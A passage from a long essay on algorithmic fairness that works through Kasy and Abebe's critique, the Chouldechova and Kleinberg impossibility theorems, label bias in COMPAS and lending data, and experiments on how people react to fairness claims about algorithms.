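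Green's proposals only partly escape the conflict between fairness metrics, despite the promise of his title. The theorem applies as long as a court detains people from groups with different base rates and can't predict perfectly. His reforms would narrow the difference in base rates or make it matter less, but many of them are beyond the power of a county court. Green accepts that some will be out of reach for now and that reformers will have to proceed piecemeal, but he argues that each reform is worth having on its own.

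### When fairness and equality move apart

The economist Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe, who led the work on the four roles, make a similar objection mathematically in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). They argue that leading definitions of fairness accept any inequality that "merit" justifies, ignore inequality outside the algorithm, and overlook inequality within groups. By merit they mean whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. If an employer can predict productivity perfectly and hires to maximise profit, the hiring is fair under these definitions, however unequal the results.

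They mainly use predictive parity, which requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit:

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid W=1, A=0] = \mathbb{E}[M \mid W=1, A=1]$$

Here $M$ is merit, $W=1$ means the person is selected, and $A$ is the group. In one of their examples, a subsidy encourages an employer to hire members of a disadvantaged group. Members of the other group start with an income of 1, everyone hired gains 1, and there are equal numbers of each of the four kinds of people.

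| | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, the employer hires every disadvantaged applicant but only the productive advantaged ones. Average merit is 0.5 among disadvantaged hires and 1 among advantaged hires, which violates predictive parity. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people, which satisfies the metric but raises the variance of incomes from 3/16 to 1/2. The example proves that fairness can increase while equality decreases. It doesn't by itself justify the subsidy, because a quarter of the people lose a job when the subsidy ends and the calculation leaves out who was paying for it.

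Kasy and Abebe then applied the idea to records of defendants scored by COMPAS, counting a score above 4 as high. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives, one that lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point, and another that predicts reoffending perfectly.

| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
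| High-scoring Black defendants who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| High-scoring white defendants who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average jail time, Black defendants | 49 days | 53 days | 66 days |
| Average jail time, white defendants | 37 days | 29 days | 43 days |

Predictive parity improves from left to right, as the gap in reoffending shrinks from 12 points to 4 and then to zero. The racial gap in jail time grows from about 12 days to about 23 when the adjustment is removed. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between racial groups increases at each step, but in their own figures that gap stays almost level under perfect prediction. The spread across all defendants grows sharply there, with the range covering the middle half of jail times going from 25 days to 60. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received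 high or low scores for reasons unrelated to how long they would have spent in jail anyway.

### Who chooses the objective

Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose what an algorithm maximises. They propose to work backwards from decisions to the importance that those decisions implicitly give to each person. If a place on a programme costs $c$ and would raise the income of someone with characteristics $x$ from $Y^0$ to $Y^1$, offering the place makes sense only if that person's weight $\omega(x)$ satisfies

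$$\omega(x) > \frac{c}{\mathbb{E}[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid x]}$$

Suppose a training place costs $1,000, and the programme accepts someone whose income would rise by $2,000 but rejects someone whose income would rise by $4,000. The accepted person's weight must be above 0.5 and the rejected person's below 0.25, so the programme values an extra dollar for the accepted person more than twice as much as one for the rejected person. Kasy and Abebe suggest using such weights as one measure of social power.

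The calculation could embarrass an institution that claims to value everyone equally. But the managers may not have known who would benefit more, and the weights don't show who set the goal. Before any analysis, an auditor also has to make what Kasy and Abebe list as normative choices about which outcomes matter, how to measure inequality and whose lives to include. Their criticism of fairness metrics therefore relies on formalisation too, but of a different quantity.

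Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, are more sceptical about leaving the remedy to the institution. They point out that a company could match Uber drivers with passengers so that drivers of every race earned the same, while still keeping everyone's pay as low as possible. Because a company may have no reason to change a profitable objective, they want tools for people outside the company. For example, residents whose streets filled with traffic from the navigation app Waze reported false road closures to send the cars elsewhere. This approach takes power seriously, though residents who divert traffic may be sending it to another neighbourhood.

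### Who does the work

All these proposals leave a central place for people with technical skills. Abebe and colleagues describe roles for computing. Green wants communities and social movements at the centre of reform, but also expects computer scientists to contribute and calls for changes to their training. *Fairness Deconstructed* (2021) recommends that data scientists study powerful people instead of defendants. It cites a finding that New York City's strictest judges were more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient. This would improve the choice of subject but still leave the research to data scientists.

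Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) objected to this arrangement before either Abebe's or Green's proposal appeared. In *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, they argue that even researchers with a broad view of data and justice put technology at the centre, when it is one means of discrimination among many. They interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations in 2017 and 2018. In four pilot interviews, nobody understood or identified with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination", so Gangadharan and Niklas rewrote their questions. Many of the groups they then interviewed began with what happened to the people they served, and treated technology as part of longer-standing oppression. Groups with more technical expertise concentrated on processes and tended to avoid analysing systematic injustice.

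Those interviews can't show which approach gets better results, and four people are too few to show how well the terms were understood across Europe. But they suggest that a researcher who asks what computing can do for a community may be asking a question the community would not have asked. This objection applies more to Abebe and colleagues' emphasis than to their claims. They were writing for a computing conference, and they call social change "the work of many hands" and say that ethnography and other disciplines can reveal what computation misses.

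Johnson and colleagues' cases give a better idea of who does the work in practice. Of the 40 algorithms they studied, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place. They picked cases with plenty of public documentation, so the proportion is weak evidence about campaigns in general. Audits mattered in several cases, but so did tenants, students, journalists and courts. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon stopped work on a tool for predicting child maltreatment, though the pilot had been running for four years.

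In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and go back to human assessments. No one in the state government could explain that person's cut, and it took three years and a court ruling to end the system. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers for the people affected spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before winning a settlement that restored their clients' original care budgets.

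## What the mathematics says about a best answer

The lawyers in Idaho challenged a formula that the state was already using. Mathematicians can sometimes object before a formula is used, by proving that no formula could do everything people want from it. Such proofs are also the most direct test of the critics' optimum claim, that the language of optimisation implies a single best answer.

### Equal precision, unequal false alarms

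Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Defendants might reasonably demand that a flag mean the same thing for every group and that wrong flags be equally common in every group. The flag's precision is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. Its true positive rate is the share of reoffenders it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these three numbers are related to one another and to the base rate, which is the share of a group that reoffends.

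Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. If the true positive rate is $TPR$, the court correctly flags $N \times p \times TPR$ people. If the precision is $PPV$, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong flags for every correct one. At a precision of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $N(1-p)$ people who would not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

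$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot TPR$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, with precision and true positive rate both at 60%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
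| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a person in group B who would not reoffend. An engineer can close that gap only by creating another. If she lowers group A's false positive rate to 17% and keeps the precision at 60%, the flags will identify only 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's. If she raises group B's false positive rate to 40% and keeps the true positive rate at 60%, only 39% of the flags in group B will be correct.

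In the Florida records behind the COMPAS dispute, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. If COMPAS had equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, partly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

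The harm depends on what the court does with a flag. In Chouldechova's simplest example, flagged defendants get the longest penalty allowed and everyone else gets the shortest. If those penalties are 12 months and 3 months, people in group A who would not reoffend serve about two months more on average than their counterparts in group B. If a flag instead brings extra support, as with some scores, the same gap gives group A extra help. The equation is the same in both cases, so it can't show which gap the court should close.

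### Why a better score would not help

Chouldechova's result is about a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express a probability in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. Calibration requires that, in each group, about 30% of the people who score 30% go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The two balance conditions require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend do too.

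A little algebra is enough to see the conflict. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. Let $x$ be the average score of reoffenders and $y$ the average score of everyone else. Balance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups, so each group's base rate $p$ must satisfy

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p$$

With base rates of 50% and 30%, this gives $x + y = 1$ and $3x + 7y = 3$. The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. Any other unequal base rates give the same solution. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the court can predict perfectly or the base rates are equal.

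Equal base rates make a fair score possible, but that score may not be useful. A court could meet all three conditions by giving every defendant the same score, equal to the shared base rate, but the judge would learn nothing about which defendants are more likely to reoffend. A yes-or-no flag can also avoid the conflict between the conditions if everyone it flags would reoffend. Both groups then have a false positive rate of zero, even if the court misses many reoffenders.

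Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their result applies however the court produces the score, so replacing the software with a panel of experienced judges would not avoid it. They do not recommend which condition to give up.

These theorems are a serious problem for the optimum claim because, read correctly, they give no grounds for expecting mathematics to supply the one fair score.

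Someone can still pick a fairness criterion without noticing. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, training a model for accuracy alone makes it calibrated for each group. The closer the score comes to the best possible accuracy, the more it violates two other standard criteria, close relatives of equalized odds and demographic parity. An engineer who ignores fairness and maximises accuracy has therefore favoured calibration over the other two criteria. Because it is easy to mistake a default for a neutral choice, this result gives the critics a better argument than the word "optimal" does.

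### Which household needs help most?

People who can't agree about error rates might still agree to help whoever needs it most. Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020), in *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, showed that this goal also has more than one reasonable meaning. In their model, each household has an income and perhaps some savings, and faces random shocks such as a medical bill or a parking ticket. A household is ruined if its savings fall below zero, and a planner has a fixed budget for reducing that risk.

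For a household with no savings, whose income is higher than its average losses, the probability of eventual ruin is

$$\psi = \frac{\beta\mu}{c}$$

where $\beta$ is the average number of shocks per month, $\mu$ is their average cost, and $c$ is the monthly income left after regular expenses. Suppose the Reeds have $2,400 left each month but face shocks that average $2,160, so their risk of ruin is 0.9. The Watsons have only $100 left, but their shocks average $40, so their risk is 0.4. The planner can give one of these households an extra $300 a month.

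| | Help neither | Help the Reeds | Help the Watsons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Reeds' risk of ruin | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The Watsons' risk of ruin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected number of ruined households | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Risk of the worst-off household | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A planner who wants as few ruined households as possible should help the Watsons, because $300 quadruples their spare income, while one who wants to protect the household in the greatest danger should help the Reeds. Both goals are easy to defend, and further calculation can't determine which to choose. If the planner could split the money, the first goal would mean giving the Watsons about $235 and the Reeds about $65, but the second would still mean giving the Reeds all of it.

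Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg prove that such reversals can affect a whole ranking. To protect the worst-off, the planner ranks households by $\beta\mu/c$, their risk of ruin. To minimise the total social cost of ruin, the planner ranks them by $w\beta\mu/c^2$, where $w$ is the social cost of that household's ruin. For some sets of households, these two rankings are exact opposites. Ranking by income alone, which is closer to how many real programmes decide eligibility, can reverse either of them. If every household's ruin counts equally, all three rankings agree when the poorer households are also at greater risk. They conflict only when some household, like the Reeds, has a comfortable income but very large bills.

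Abebe and colleagues later used this result to show that formalisation makes people say exactly what they want, but it can do that only if someone compares the goals. A welfare office that bought software built for one goal would get a single list and might never learn that the other goal would have reversed it.

### Choices inside the problem

The choice of goal is only one of the value judgements involved in optimisation. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, find such judgements throughout the process. Somebody decides who controls the decision and what the options are. A model for setting a regulatory fine, for example, might have one variable, the dollar amount, and leave out the hearings and negotiations that normally produce a fine. Somebody also decides which limits to treat as fixed, what to measure and how precisely.

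In the subsidy problem, the budget is fixed at $300, so the planner can find out how best to spend it but not whether it is enough. The planner also chooses only among payments, although cheaper health care might help the Reeds more than any payment if their shocks are mostly medical bills. Anyone can still propose cheaper care, but an official who sees only the result has no reason to think of it. This is a small example of what critics mean by displacement.

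Even after someone has settled all of this, the computer may not find the best answer. Engineers often replace a hard problem with an easier one, or accept a solution that is nearly optimal. Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg prove that minimising the total is computationally hard in general, so nobody should expect a fast method that always finds the exact optimum. They also give an algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the user likes, with a stated margin of error. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum worry about people who use an approximation without such a guarantee and still call the result optimal.

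There may also be more than one best model. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites research by Emily Black and colleagues suggesting that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. If one of them treats groups more equally, a company can switch to it without losing accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that a less discriminatory model of equal quality is almost always available. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, since equally accurate models can also be equally unfair, but a company still has good reason to look for one.

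Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum warn against treating optimisation as a justification for action. Their warning is close to the optimum claim but easier to defend, because it concerns what people do with a result. They show how the mistake could happen but don't measure how often it does.

### When the records are wrong

Measurement is a particular problem for the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is measured against records that may be wrong. Suppose 100 people apply for loans and 80 of them would repay, but the bank's records wrongly mark 20 of those 80 as defaulters. A model that is right about everyone will match the records for only 80 people, so the bank will measure its accuracy as 80%. A model that copies the records will score 100%, although it is wrong about 20 people.

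Now suppose the applicants come from two groups of 50, each with 40 people who would repay, and all 20 errors are in group B's records.

| | Correct model | Model that copies the records |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Approved in group B | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Gap in approval rates | 0 points | 40 points |
| Accuracy against the records | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy against the truth | 100% | 80% |

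According to the bank's figures, equal approval rates reduce accuracy by 20 points. In reality they don't reduce it at all, and 20 more people get loans that they will repay. Cooper and Abrams had this kind of mistake in mind when they complained that researchers treat the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as a discovery.

But suppose the records are right, and only 20 people in group B would repay. If the bank requires equal approval rates, it must make at least 20 mistakes, however good its model is. Say it approves $k$ people in each group, where $k$ is between 20 and 40. It turns away $40-k$ people in group A who would have repaid and lends to $k-20$ people in group B who will default. That adds up to 20 mistakes, and any $k$ outside this range leads to more. When the labels are accurate, a constraint that rules out the best model can't improve on it, so this trade-off is a theorem.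 The size of the loss depends on the fairness metric, though. Equal opportunity would add no mistakes here, because a perfect model approves everyone who would repay in both groups.

The theorem is about the best possible model, and real models are usually worse. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) note in *Unlocking Fairness* that a fairness constraint might improve a model's predictions for new people by stopping it from fitting quirks of its training records too closely. This improvement would be incidental and can't be relied on.

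The bank's files, the two models and their scores are identical in both versions of the story, so no calculation with those files can show the bank which version is true. The bank needs outside evidence, for example from lending to some of the people its records mark as bad risks.

### Simulated bias

Wick and colleagues tested this idea two years before Cooper and Abrams published their critique. They complained that researchers cited label bias as a reason to build fairer models but ignored it when testing them. Nobody has the true labels for real decisions, so they simulated them. In some experiments they generated all the data, with no connection between group and true outcome. In others they took the COMPAS records, treated the recorded outcomes as true, selected cases so that both groups reoffended equally often, and then corrupted the labels.

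The fairer models were less accurate when tested against the corrupted labels, as most of the literature would predict, but more accurate when tested against the original labels. When the COMPAS experiment was repeated without removing the real difference between the groups, fairness at first reduced accuracy even against the original labels, and improved it only after enough bias had been added.

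The result follows partly from Wick and colleagues' assumption that the groups were truly equal, and they admit it can look obvious. They write that the earlier findings of a trade-off are sound under different assumptions, and that practitioners must judge which assumptions fit their case. According to the decision notice from NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, reviewers found its technical contribution and experiments lacking but accepted it for its ideas. One reviewer said the paper had already changed how they thought about some parts of algorithmic fairness.

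Wick and colleagues also simulated selection bias, which arises when the people in the training records are unrepresentative. Two common fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. One of them was reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others. A third method did better because it enforced equal approval rates on a large set of representative, unlabeled cases. *How to be fair?* (2024) returned to these experiments and found that reweighing did correct selection bias, but not label bias. Its success with selection bias therefore seems to depend on details of how the bias arises. An engineer would need to understand what is wrong with the records before choosing a method.

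### A test on court records

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply a similar argument to real records from Broward County. They trained a series of models, from one that simply maximised accuracy to one that labelled Black people and everyone else high risk at nearly the same rate. Accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for others. They then compared the two extreme models with data on who was rearrested within two years. Their tables cover 1,244 people and give the following results, if "positive" means low risk, as it does in the article's conclusion:

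| | Most accurate model | Model with nearly equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Others labelled high risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 90 | 3 |
| Labelled low risk but rearrested | 231 | 421 |
| Labels that matched the rearrest data | 74% | 66% |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the drop in accuracy is not a real loss. A court wants to know who will commit a violent crime, but the data show who gets arrested, often for something minor. They cite survey figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. They reason that a fairness constraint doesn't make the public less safe if it corrects for about as much bias as the arrest data contain.

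The reasoning is valid, but their results don't show that the condition holds. They have no data on crimes that didn't lead to an arrest, and they acknowledge that no reliable data on these exist. They estimate that Black people receive COMPAS risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people, but this measures bias in the scores, not bias in arrests. They also say they controlled for criminal history, but the variables listed in their appendix include no count of earlier arrests or convictions.

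The fairer model achieved nearly equal rates by labelling almost everyone low risk, much like the uninformative score that gives every defendant the same number. A correction for over-policing of Black neighbourhoods should mostly change the labels of Black defendants, but this model also gave a low-risk label to 171 of the 179 non-Black defendants who were later rearrested. Bias against Black people can't explain those cases. There may be good reasons to release nearly everyone, but then the court doesn't need a score.

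Their results with equalized odds, which they describe as equivalent, are more favourable to their argument. Adding that constraint raised total mistakes only from 292 to 300. The number of people wrongly labelled high risk fell from 141 to 39, while the number of rearrested people labelled low risk rose from 151 to 261. Overall accuracy hardly changed because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Whether the new model is better depends on how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed crime, a value that Corbett-Davies and colleagues called $c$.

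Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications from 2019, which Khern-am-nuai co-wrote. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by about 6%. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. But accuracy meant agreement with lenders' past decisions, so if the lenders had discriminated, a correct decision by the model could count as an error. The data include no repayments, so they don't show how many of the additional borrowers could have afforded their loans.

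### Systems that do many jobs

The theorems and experiments in this section assume that each person belongs to a known group, gets one of a few possible decisions and has a correct outcome that someone could in principle record. These assumptions fit a risk score used in court, but usually not a general-purpose language model. If someone asks the model for a cover letter, there is no approval rate to compare and no later event that proves the letter right or wrong. The developer may not know the user's race or sex, and the letter might be about another person.

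A tester could send the model pairs of requests that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the letters. This resembles individual fairness and has the same difficulty that Dwork and colleagues recognised, because someone has to decide how different two letters may be. A slightly cooler tone might matter a great deal in a job reference but not at all in a complaint about a parking fine.

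Group metrics apply when an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, but the result describes that employer's use of the model and may not hold for another employer. Chouldechova's formula shows why. Suppose the model selects 60% of suitable applicants and 40% of unsuitable ones in both groups. At a firm where half the applicants in each group are suitable, 60% of those selected from either group will be suitable, so the groups have equal precision and equal error rates. At a firm where 50% of one group and 30% of the other are suitable, precision will be 60% for the first group and 39% for the second, although the model has not changed.

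The portability trap that Selbst and colleagues described in words follows here from arithmetic. To advertise a single fairness score for a language model, a developer would have to choose one task and one population for the test, and most customers would be using the model for something else. Each customer can measure fairness for a particular use, but the developer can't measure it once for all of them.

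### Can formal work correct itself?

The mathematics mostly supports the researchers on the optimum claim. They showed that common fairness criteria conflict, that two sensible ways of helping poor households can produce opposite lists, and that a measured loss of accuracy may come from bad records. These results correct the field's own simpler ideas, and critics would have had trouble making the corrections as precisely without mathematics. Abebe and colleagues mean this kind of work when they describe computing as rebuttal.

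The field's history is a reason to be cautious about how long such corrections will last. Darlington showed in 1971 that several definitions of test fairness were incompatible, and computer scientists had to establish much the same thing again in 2016. Even when a theorem is well known, a company can still choose the metric on which its product does best. Training for accuracy alone also tends to favour calibration, so an engineer who has never heard of the theorem will usually end up favouring that definition of fairness without having argued for it.

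The critics have a stronger case when they argue that some answers must come from outside mathematics. A mathematician can calculate what follows if 20 of a bank's records are wrong, or if one needless detention is a quarter as bad as a violent crime. But finding out whether the records are wrong requires fieldwork, new data or a lender willing to risk some money. People have to decide how bad a needless detention is through political argument, and those who might be detained have a strong claim to take part.

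## Experiments on whether mathematics and fairness claims win acceptance

The authority claim predicts that people who join that political argument will give a fairness formula more respect than it deserves. Experimenters can test this prediction, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a county announces that its bail score has equal error rates for every race, and residents become more willing to accept it. The mathematics may have impressed them. They may instead trust any computer more than the local judges, with or without a fairness metric. Or they may be glad that the score treats groups equally, and would have reacted the same way to a plain sentence saying so. Only the first explanation would support the authority claim.

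### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that researchers there were too easily impressed by equations. To test this, Eriksson recruited 200 American adults for *The nonsense math effect* (2012) through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience reading research reports.

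Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers. One was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait in Australia, and the other was about how a criminal record affects Black and white job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects":

$$T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f$$

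The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else its symbols could represent. Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100, and Eriksson subtracted the rating of the abstract without the equation from the rating of the one with it. Each abstract included the equation for half of the participants, so any real difference in quality between the two papers should cancel out.

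| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points | 5 to 22 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points | 2 to 8 |

The confidence intervals are calculated from the spread of ratings that Eriksson reports. The overall gain is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

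Accounts of the experiment differ about medicine. Eriksson's abstract lists it with mathematics and science among the fields that showed no effect, but the results section says the effect appeared only outside mathematics, science and technology. Plus' *The nonsense maths effect* (2013), a summary for general readers, leaves medicine out. The result for medicine comes from only 16 people and is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the one in the humanities, so it doesn't show whether doctors are susceptible.

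The experiment also doesn't show what impressed people, because Eriksson didn't test a nonsensical sentence without an equation. Participants may have been impressed by the mention of a model rather than by the equation, and some may have reasonably assumed that the full paper explained the symbols. People may also be impressed by any expertise they lack, not just mathematics. Eriksson cites an experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

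A search for the paper by name turns up press and blog coverage but no replication. A result from 200 people and one equation needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but it is still the most direct evidence for the authority claim, because the mathematics contributed nothing except its appearance. Many judges and city officials presumably have degrees in the fields where the effect appeared. But Eriksson's participants were rating research for 50 cents, with nothing at stake, while a defence lawyer whose client may go to jail because of a formula has a strong reason to find out what the symbols mean.

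Understanding a formula may also make people less willing to accept it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 studies by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), describes research by Saha and colleagues in which people who understood a mathematical definition of fairness were more likely to reject it. This is only a correlation, and people who follow mathematics easily may differ from others in other ways. But if the pattern is general, people who don't understand a fairness metric would be the most likely to accept it.

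### Computers compared with people

Researchers have much more often studied whether people consider algorithms fairer than human decision-makers. Fourteen of the studies Starke and colleagues reviewed made this comparison, and their results conflict. When Helberger and colleagues asked people who would make a fairer decision, 54% chose artificial intelligence or a computer and 33% chose a human. Marcinkowski and colleagues likewise found that people considered algorithms fairer for university admissions. Several other studies, mostly about criminal justice and hiring, found that people considered human decisions fairer, mainly because they thought algorithms would miss context and qualities that are hard to measure. Others found no difference.

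The kind of decision explains some of the conflict. Nagtegaal found that people preferred algorithms for simple decisions, where they thought computers were more objective, and humans for complex ones, where individual circumstances matter. Bail can look simple or complex, depending on whether the task is to add up previous arrests or to understand why someone missed a court date. A county that presents its score as a routine calculation might therefore win more acceptance than one that describes everything a judge has to weigh, even if both use the same score.

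Even if people consistently preferred algorithms, that would not show that mathematics confers authority, because they may choose the computer out of distrust for the human. In Miller and Keiser's experiment on policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when they felt that the human decision-makers didn't represent their group. This result fits Porter's account of why officials turn to numbers.

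In one study in the review, A. J. Wang found in 2018 that people were more willing to accept discriminatory outcomes from an algorithm than from a person, which is closer to what critics fear. But the result concerns who made the decision, and doesn't show that a fairness metric would make people still more accepting. Most of the research in the review comes from Western democracies, with 23 of the 39 studies from the United States, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

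### Calling a system fair

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, come closest to isolating the effect of a fairness claim. They ran two experiments with 1,193 American residents, 598 of whom read about hiring and 595 about bail. Everyone read that an algorithm had learned from past human decisions and now recommended whom to interview or release. The control group read nothing more. The other participants read one of three further descriptions:

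- The fair algorithm "was found to be treating members of all demographic groups equally", and was equally likely to recommend people with similar records whatever their group.
- The affirmative algorithm favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination.
- The discriminatory algorithm favoured groups that had historically been privileged.

Participants then rated the algorithm on four seven-point scales. The next table shows how much higher the average rating was for the fair algorithm than for the control.

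| Rating | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | +0.67 | +1.14 |
| Support | +0.59 | +0.81 |
| Trust | +0.44 (not significant) | +0.88 |
| Objectivity | +0.41 (not significant) | +0.57 |

People therefore do support an algorithm more when they are told it is fair. The two non-significant results are weak evidence of no effect, because both would have passed the usual threshold if Lima and colleagues had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

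The description expressed equal treatment in ordinary words, with no metric, error rate or formula, so the experiments measured the appeal of fairness but not any added appeal of stating it mathematically. Of the four scales, objectivity comes closest to measuring scientific standing, because participants used it to rate whether the algorithm's recommendations were logical, rational and based on all the factors. Objectivity also showed the smallest gain in both experiments, so people seem to have welcomed fair treatment without coming to see the algorithm as much more scientific.

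The participants' response was also reasonable. The description presented equal treatment as a finding, which they had no reason to doubt, and learning that a system treats similar people alike is a good reason to support it. To confirm critics' view that fairness claims win undeserved acceptance, an experimenter would have to test whether people accept a weak or misleading claim, such as a certificate from a vendor that profits if people believe it.

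More worryingly, Lima and colleagues found that telling participants about past discrimination had no significant effect on their ratings of any algorithm. Before reading about the algorithm, some participants read that companies or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups, and that the effects continued. Critics would expect this to make them more suspicious, because the algorithm had learned from those same institutions' decisions. Participants may have thought that a finding of equal treatment had already dealt with the problem. But treating people with similar criminal records equally doesn't correct any bias in those records, and the background information apparently did not lead participants to make that objection.

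Conservatives and liberals rated the fair algorithm about equally. In the hiring experiment, however, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm. In the bail experiment, participants who were not white rated it higher than white participants did on all four scales. A promise of equal treatment can therefore appeal to people who would disagree about whether the system should make up for past injustice.

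### Showing people the error rates

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm would decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates by gender, age and race. In one version, every rate was between 6.2% and 6.5%. In the other, the rates were very unequal, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Workers had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. The researchers then randomly told each worker that they had passed or failed, and asked them to rate the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale.

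Among the 579 workers in the analysis, those who saw the unequal table gave ratings 0.40 points lower than those who saw the nearly equal one, and those who had failed gave ratings 1.03 points lower than those who had passed. The fairness metric did affect ratings, but the algorithm's decision about the worker had more than twice the effect. If the same is true in court, a good fairness score may reassure the public but do little to persuade the defendants whom the judge detains.

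Every worker saw a table of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether equal error rates raise acceptance or unequal ones lower it. A county that publishes a good score might gain no more acceptance than one that publishes none. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of showing numbers from the effect of the information in them. A sentence saying that the algorithm made more mistakes with women might have had the same effect as the table.

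Some other comparisons count against the idea that technical expertise impresses people in general. Wang and colleagues told some workers that the algorithm used machine learning and others that experts had written its rules by hand. They also varied who had built it. Neither factor made a significant difference to perceived fairness on average, and workers who knew less about computers rated the process as slightly less fair than those who knew more. If people were in awe of technology they didn't understand, the less knowledgeable workers should have rated it as fairer. But none of the workers saw an equation, so this doesn't contradict Eriksson's result.

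Who built the algorithm mattered when the error rates were unequal. According to the researchers' statistical model, the table showing unequal error rates lowered ratings by about a point if an outside company had built the algorithm, and hardly at all if a team within the organisation had. The researchers tested ten interactions of this kind and had not predicted this one, so the finding needs to be replicated. It suggests that people may judge the same error rates more or less harshly depending on who built the algorithm.

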